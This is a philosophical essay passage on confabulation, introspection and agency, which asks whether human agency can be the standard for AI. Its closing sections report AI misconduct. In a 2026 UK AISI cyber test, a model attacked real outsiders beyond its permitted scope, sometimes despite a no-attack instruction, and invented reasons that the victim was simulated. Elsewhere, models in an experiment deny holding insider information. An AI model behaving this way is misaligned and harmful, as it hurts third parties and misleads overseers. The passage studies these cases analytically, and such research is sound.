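Both of these theories treat a self-report as a description of something already there. But suppose a colleague asks when you are leaving and you say "at six". You are making up your mind, not predicting your behaviour from the evidence, and if you then leave at six, that is partly because you said you would.

David Velleman built a theory of agency on this. He thinks people have a strong desire to know what they are doing, and that they satisfy it mainly by doing what they expect themselves to do. On this theory, an intention is an expectation that makes itself come true. In *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, Velleman (2000) says that the psychological research supports the theory only indirectly, because most of it comes from experimenters who had forced the motive to show itself. Such research shows how the mechanism behaves under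 stress rather than how it normally works, and Wegner's evidence has the same weakness.

Richard Moran is more interested in beliefs. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky rather than examine your mind, and your answer settles what you believe. As de Bruin explains, Moran therefore thinks the findings on confabulation are irrelevant to a person's authority over her beliefs. In his view, she has that authority because it is up to her what to believe, not because she is the best witness to what is going on in her head.

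Victoria McGeer shares much of this view. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, she uses Moran's thought experiment about a woman who can observe everything in her own mind without error, as a telepath might, but can't influence any of it. McGeer concludes that accurate observation can't be what gives people their special authority about themselves, because something is still badly wrong with this woman as an agent despite her perfect accuracy.

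McGeer and Moran disagree about how people make their words true. De Bruin's example is a smoker who sincerely concludes that she should quit, but keeps smoking. Her partner suggests that she ask her friends not to offer her cigarettes. For Moran, managing herself like this isn't an exercise of rational authority, because she is treating her own mind as if it were somebody else's. McGeer thinks it's a perfectly good way to live up to what she said. McGeer also stresses that other people hold us to our words. When our actions don't match what we said, we can retract our words, apologise or change how we act. McGeer's account seems more realistic, and it gives self-observation a role that Moran's doesn't.

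The commitment view is strongest at explaining what happens after a report. People who have defended a reversed opinion may go on to hold it, and Helen may really put experience first next time because she said she did. If she doesn't, McGeer's account also explains why she owes Imran or her manager more than a correction of fact, since she has failed to live up to her own description.

This view works much less well for the past. A commitment that a student makes now can't change who steered the mouse a minute ago, or when she first felt an urge to move her wrist. *Authoring choices and constructing the self*, a blog post on confabulation, tries to extend the view to a shopper who praises identical goods. It suggests that she becomes the author of her choice by giving what she takes to be her best reason for it. That may be true of her liking for the pair from then on, but it can't be true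 of the choice, which she had already made. The officer who asks why a driver ran a light is also asking about a choice already made.

The same post mentions Timothy Wilson's finding that when people explain an attitude, the attitude sometimes changes and may not be stable afterwards. The change supports the commitment view, since it means that giving reasons can shape attitudes. But the possible instability weakens the view a little further, because a commitment is supposed to last.

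Commitment may also help explain why the people who chose homes reported their weights accurately, even though their reports were about past choices. The experimenters had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. Someone who decided after five pairs that size mattered most, and then stuck to that for the other 95, would report her weights correctly because she had set them herself. Morris and colleagues found no strong sign that people's weights shifted during the task, but a rule adopted that early would be hard to detect. They could test for it by asking half the participants to state their weights after 50 choices. If stating them made the next 50 choices fit the statement more closely, some of the apparent self-knowledge would be self-control.

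### Training people to notice

Adam Morris, who led the research on homes and films, has proposed that inattention explains some of the failures. In a famous experiment, people who are busy watching something else fail to see a gorilla walk through the scene. They could see it if they attended to it, unlike a word that flashes up too briefly to read. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people miss some events in their own minds for the same reason, and that they could learn to notice them. If so, Nisbett and Wilson's participants may have been capable of noticing how they judged things, even though they didn't.

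The proposal covers only fairly high-level mental events. A woman who is asked whether murder is common might notice that she is judging by how easily examples come to mind, but nobody expects her to notice how her memory finds them.

Therapists and meditation teachers have long taken something like this for granted, and their clients often say that they have become more aware of their own thoughts. Morris gives these reports little weight, since the clients could be mistaken, and looks for objective measures. There are a few:

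- When researchers direct people's attention to their reactions and ask them to predict their scores on tests of implicit bias, they acknowledge more bias afterwards, which suggests that they weren't fully aware of it before.
- In a 2019 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, people made difficult visual judgements, rated their confidence and got feedback on how well the ratings matched their accuracy. Their ratings improved, and the improvement carried over to a memory task.
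- After guided interviews about their experience, people detect more swapped choices, and their reports of things like inner speech match brain activity better. People with epilepsy say that they can recognise a coming seizure earlier.

Morris rightly calls this evidence very limited. The feedback may have taught people to infer their accuracy from clues such as hesitation. The interviews about swapped choices took place after the choice, so they can't have made anyone pay more attention while choosing. They probably helped people remember. Morris allows for this, because it's also disputed whether people who miss the gorilla never see it or see it and immediately forget it, but helping people remember is a different remedy from training them to pay attention.

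He also describes how to test the idea properly. People tend to like things more after seeing them several times, but they usually deny that familiarity influenced them. Researchers could give some people a course in attending to their own reactions, without mentioning familiarity, and see whether they started to report its influence. To check that people weren't just guessing from a theory, the researchers could also show some items many times in a row, which doesn't increase liking. Someone who had only inferred that familiarity increases liking would wrongly report an effect for these items too, while someone who could observe her own reactions would not. Matched observers could take the same course. If it helped people explain themselves more than others, introspection would be the likely reason.

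Training of this kind would be slow. The events may last a tenth of a second or less, people have to watch for them while doing something else, and they may not like what they find. A guided interview can take more than half an hour to cover a single moment. Training can also teach people what to say, as it may have done with Honoria Wells's observers, so Morris wants to check the trained reports against behaviour.

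Even successful training in introspection would leave some questions that only an experiment could answer. A trained shopper might notice that the last pair of stockings felt nicer than the others, but she would have to shuffle the row and choose again to find out whether it felt nicer because it was last.

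## Whether human agency can be the standard for judging AI systems

People who ask whether an AI system is really an agent usually compare it with a human being, but they can have quite different things in mind. They could be comparing it with any of these facts about the driver at the red light:

- How acting feels to her. It seems to her that she is the one pressing the accelerator and that she could brake instead.
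- How she would ordinarily describe what she did. She saw the light, thought about the van, made up her mind and then carried out her decision, knowing why.
- What other people can observe her doing. She keeps the car in its lane, slows down for a child, takes another street when hers is closed, and gets home.

The experiments on people cast the most doubt on the ordinary description, because people often don't know what moved them and can't say exactly when they decided. They cast somewhat less doubt on feelings of agency, which are probably accurate most of the time, though someone can have them without acting or act without having them. The experiments cast almost no doubt on the observable facts, because they depend on those facts. For example, researchers could work out how much renters cared about kitchens only because the renters chose homes in a consistent pattern.

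It would therefore be odd to reject an AI system for failing to match the ordinary description of agency, which people don't match either. Observable abilities are a better standard, though they don't amount to a single test. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* lists five that can vary separately: pursuing goals, acting without someone else's prompt, affecting the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has lost most of their ability to affect the world directly but kept the other four abilities. A chatbot that only answers questions has little ability to act unprompted or affect the world directly, while a model that operates software for hours has more of both abilities.

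Acting for reasons is the hardest of the five to define. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to do so. Research on people suggests that there must be. Helen, the recruiter, could reflect on the idea that experience matters most, but not on the bias that tipped her decision. If acting for a reason always required the ability to reflect on what really moved the person to act, much ordinary human behaviour would not count as acting for reasons.

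### "Humans confabulate too"

Humans confabulate too. This is a common reply, and a good one, to the argument that Claude is not an agent because it gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. The argument assumes that agents know what they are doing. But if false explanations ruled out agency, they would also rule it out for the stocking shoppers and for P.S., the patient who gave a false explanation of why his hand had pointed to a shovel.

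But the reply gives no reason to think that the model *is* an agent. If a vending machine printed "I picked this one because you looked tired" on every receipt, its explanation would be at least as false as those the shoppers gave, and nobody would take that as evidence that the machine is an agent.

Even as a defence, the reply needs more than the fact that humans sometimes confabulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a model has a 20 per cent chance of being an agent, and then reads a false explanation from it. If agents and non-agents that produce text both give false explanations 40 per cent of the time, her estimate should stay at 20 per cent. If non-agents do so 80 per cent of the time, it should fall:

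P(agent, given a false explanation) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

So a false explanation could still count somewhat against a model's agency, even though people give them too. Nobody knows the real rates.

The human and machine errors may also differ in kind. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two language models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained the same text, and because that text determines the model's state, no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option had been chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the text instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that answer a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

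The models could therefore retain a choice, but they had not made one in the first game. A shopper who gives the wrong reason for picking a pair of stockings has still made a choice, whereas a model can report and even explain a choice it had not made until someone asked about it.

### Whether a missing experience settles it

Some people argue that humans know from inner experience that they are agents, and that a model has no agency because it has no inner experience.

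The premise about people is too strong. Feeling in control doesn't prove that a person is in control, as the students with the shared mouse showed. The helpers in facilitated communication wrote messages without feeling that they were writing them. And if experience were the only proof of agency, the police officer would have no proof that the driver was an agent. The premise about models is unproven, because nobody can reliably establish that a model has no experiences.

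A better version of the argument treats experience as part of responsible agency, rather than proof of it. Perhaps someone who can't care about what they do can't be to blame for it, and perhaps caring requires feeling. Errors of introspection don't refute this view, because a person can care deeply about something and be wrong about how her caring influenced her.

### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List sets experience aside. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

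- Intentional agency. It acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities. It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control. Its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

To decide whether a system meets the conditions for free will, List would ask whether they belong to the best explanation of its behaviour. A thermostat can be described as wanting the room to be warm and believing that it's cold, but a description of its switch is simpler and explains just as much. List would therefore not credit it with free will, and says the same of a basic chess computer. Explanations of human behaviour that leave out goals and choices are seldom useful, and the same may be true of a sufficiently complex AI system.

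A computer program can be deterministic, so it's not obvious how it could have alternatives. List's answer depends on how finely one describes the program. Suppose that 100 of its exact states fit the description "it has wood and needs a tool", and that 60 of them lead it to make an axe and 40 a pickaxe. Only one outcome is possible given the exact state, but both are possible given just the description. List thinks that people's options also exist at this coarser level, where we explain actions by beliefs and goals rather than brain cells.

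Even the weather has alternatives of this kind, since "the sky is grey" fits some states of the atmosphere that lead to rain and some that don't. List can reply that the weather isn't an intentional agent. But then it is mainly intentional agency, rather than having alternatives, that distinguishes people from the weather. And a libertarian who wants alternatives with everything exactly the same will not accept List's kind as a substitute.

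List gives a test for causal control that researchers could apply. An intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of an arm if the arm would stay down without the intention and would still go up with it in other similar circumstances.

In 2025 the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela applied List's approach to two agents built on language models. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes both: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Such systems combine a language model with memory and planning, so they can break a goal into steps and change tactics when something goes wrong. Martela concludes that the only workable way to explain their behaviour is to attribute goals, alternatives and control to them. He calls this "functional free will" and doesn't claim that it involves consciousness.

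Voyager is a much better example than the drone, which has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. Even for Voyager, "only workable" is a strong claim. Researchers who can trace a model's internal features may eventually explain more of its behaviour without mentioning goals, and it would be strange if a system lost its free will because someone built a better instrument. List's account can avoid this problem by treating a successful explanation as a sign of real abilities rather than as what those abilities consist in. On that reading, researchers using the better instrument would discover that the earlier explanation had been wrong.

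### Whose goal it is

A goal can seem to explain behaviour without driving it. Shkolnikov had the same two models play Alpha, a fictional trading system that had profited from an inside tip, and asked them whether Alpha had received any non-public information. Telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns made them more likely to say no, which looks like lying for the sake of profit.

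If profit had been the motive, the stated objective should have reduced the models' preference for denial when denial would lose the money. Instead, with a positively worded question, it raised one model's preference for denial by 3 percentage points in that case, compared with 12 when denial protected the gains. For the other model, the increases were 4 and 9 points. The comparison was exploratory, and the models had not reliably registered which answer was profitable, so this isn't firm evidence that profit played no part. But it is the right sort of test, and it closely resembles List's test for control.

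Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. An objective might instead come from the prompt, from training, or from the surrounding software that keeps calling the model until a task is finished. If the model stops when someone removes that software, the persistence wasn't its own. If the model continues, that is little evidence that the persistence is its own, because a language model produces text until it generates a signal to stop. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that has established agency in a model from its deceptive behaviour.

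The demand for causal evidence seems right, but the one about origins is more doubtful. Helen's employer gave her the objective of finding a warehouse manager, and her upbringing presumably gave her the wish to do her job well. If an objective stopped being one's own whenever something external explained it, few people would have objectives of their own. Shkolnikov grants agency to bacteria and Venus flytraps, whose objectives came from evolution. The comparison with humans is useful here because it rules out a condition that people would fail.

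A more informative question would be how firmly a system holds an objective now. Researchers could check whether the objective persists when the prompt changes, whether the system pursues it even when doing so hinders its other goals, and whether the system drops it when there is good reason to.

### Robots, emotions and blame

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to List, accepts his three conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, "functional autonomy", a system pursues fixed ends flexibly. "Strong free will" also requires the system to revise its ultimate goals in the light of values, which, according to the paper, takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. Moral responsibility further requires sensitivity to norms and reflective access to one's reasons. The paper places all current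 AI systems at the lowest level.

They worry that developers will otherwise escape blame by saying that the system decided. That danger is real, but there are ways to prevent it without denying that the system is an agent. Helen is an agent, and a tribunal can still hold her company liable for what she did. List also separates free will from responsibility, since he thinks responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. The reply accuses him of treating goals and beliefs as mere summaries with no causal power, but his condition of causal control requires them to make a difference.

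The requirement of reflective access would also be hard for people to meet if it meant access to the reason that actually decided the matter. Helen didn't have that access. She could think about reasons and answer for them, but if that is all the requirement means, some models might meet that part of the standard too.

The reply bases the link with emotion partly on experiments about how people judge robots. *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, describes future robots that look, talk and act just like humans but have sophisticated computers instead of brains. According to Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019), a commentary on this research, people are more willing to attribute free will to a robot when told it is conscious, and emotional experience matters most. The researchers' explanation is that free and responsible agents have to care about their choices,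 and that caring requires the capacity to feel emotion. Feltz and colleagues, who edited the book in which the study appeared, say the results tentatively support this idea.

One difficulty is that the word "conscious" has several meanings. The dictionary definitions that Sytsma and Snater collected in the supplemental materials for *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will* include "aware of what one is doing" and "deliberate; intentional". Someone who learns that a robot is conscious may therefore assume that it acts deliberately, which would make it seem freer whether or not it feels anything. The special weight of emotion is harder to explain this way.

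Even a perfect study of this kind would only show how people describe free agents. People's ordinary descriptions of themselves have turned out to be wrong in several ways, so they can't settle whether a robot without emotions could be free, though they are a better guide to how people will treat robots.

People who judge AI systems by the standard of human agency are also likely to be influenced by anything that reads like emotion. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes of "a diffuse feeling of unease" at the prospect of being erased. Readers know what unease is like and supply the feeling from their own experience, which Khadangi calls "human projective introspection". Developers train language models on text by people who had such feelings, so a model can produce similar sentences whether or not it has any. In a 2024 study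 by Colombatto and Fleming that Khadangi cites, most participants gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious, and those who used it more often rated the chance higher.

Readers can make the same mistake about agency. "I decided to check the file again" sounds like a report of a decision, because readers know what deciding is like. The "I" may also be unclear. Khadangi lists several things it could refer to, including the model, the service, the conversation and a character the model is playing. Anyone who wants to blame the system first has to say which of these they mean.

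### An attack that the model called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into computer systems. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but AISI had left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it attacked the software project of someone unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

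During the attack, the model had written that its target was a simulated person. If it believed this, its behaviour would be easier to excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the episode without any internet access:

1. They stopped the record of the run just before a key step in the attack and replaced it with a summary, as developers often do when a task becomes too long for a model to process in full.
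2. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.
3. In some copies, they let the model carry on with the task for up to 50 turns.
4. In other copies, they asked it directly about the target and the limits of the test.

With about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the test, yet it continued the attack just as often as before. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25.

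The replays don't show that the model recognised the harm *while* it was attacking. The answers and the attacks came from separate copies, and a direct question changes the text that the model is working from, as it did in Shkolnikov's guessing game. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked their question after every turn of an attack, the model said more and more often that the target was simulated. So we can't assume that the model knew it was doing wrong and did it anyway. If it did, the mismatch between its answers and its attacks would be no evidence against agency, because a person who did the same would be a hypocrite or weak-willed, and both are agents.

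The model's arguments that the target was simulated were often bad. In 17 per cent of its answers about whether the target was real, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so this person had to be part of the exercise. This assumes the exercise called for the attack. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, from any model they questioned, favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning and think it probably serves the goal of completing the task. Helen found reasons to prefer Daniel in a similar way, though "motivated" here needn't mean the model felt a wish.

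If agency depends on how acting feels, the replays don't support any verdict on whether the model has it. Nobody knows whether attacking felt like anything to the model, and nobody can find out from its written reasoning. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, wrote "Given the risk of harming real people, I should weigh" in a run where it went on to attack. Readers will easily take that as a sign of a troubled conscience, which is what Khadangi warns about.

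The ways people ordinarily describe agents would probably fit the model only in part. Its behaviour makes it natural to say that it "decided" or "excused itself". But if the robot experiments are a guide, many people would hesitate to call it free or blame it unless they thought it could feel something, such as guilt.

The AI system's observable abilities support a more definite conclusion, since it pursued a goal over many steps and changed its methods when they failed. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind and examined why each model stopped when it did.

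| Model | Runs that reached the final stage of an attack | Main reason written for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
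| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but on this evidence GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. The comparison relies on what the models wrote, which may be incomplete. Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2 per cent of its runs.

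Mythos 5 therefore responded to some reasons and not others. An obstacle could stop it, and an instruction did so in 22 of 25 runs, but the facts about the victim never did. It looks like an agent that pursues goals, but a poor candidate for moral responsibility on any view that requires moral reasons to guide an agent's actions. Someone could object that it recognised those reasons when asked. Whether that counts depends on whether answering and attacking are part of the same process. This is much like the difficulty of deciding whether Helen's bias was part of her professional judgement.

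List's test for causal control also applies to the replays, which don't settle what caused the attack. If the belief that the target was simulated had controlled the attack, the model should have stopped once it lost that belief. To the extent that its answers reveal what it believed, it didn't stop, so the belief looks more like an excuse than a cause. The wish to finish the task, in List's thin sense of "wish", is a likelier cause. Researchers could test this by telling the model that someone had already retrieved the data. If it then left the target alone, and in similar situations attacked only when the data was still missing, the goal would have made the difference.

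Shkolnikov would presumably answer that AISI supplied this goal and that the surrounding software kept the model working on it. Both are true, but nobody told the model to attack an outsider. If an employee breaks into a neighbour's office to meet a sales target, the break-in is still her own act, even though someone else set the target.

The Sharif philosophers hold that responsibility stays with people, and the people involved acted without a theory of machine agency. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. It now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.
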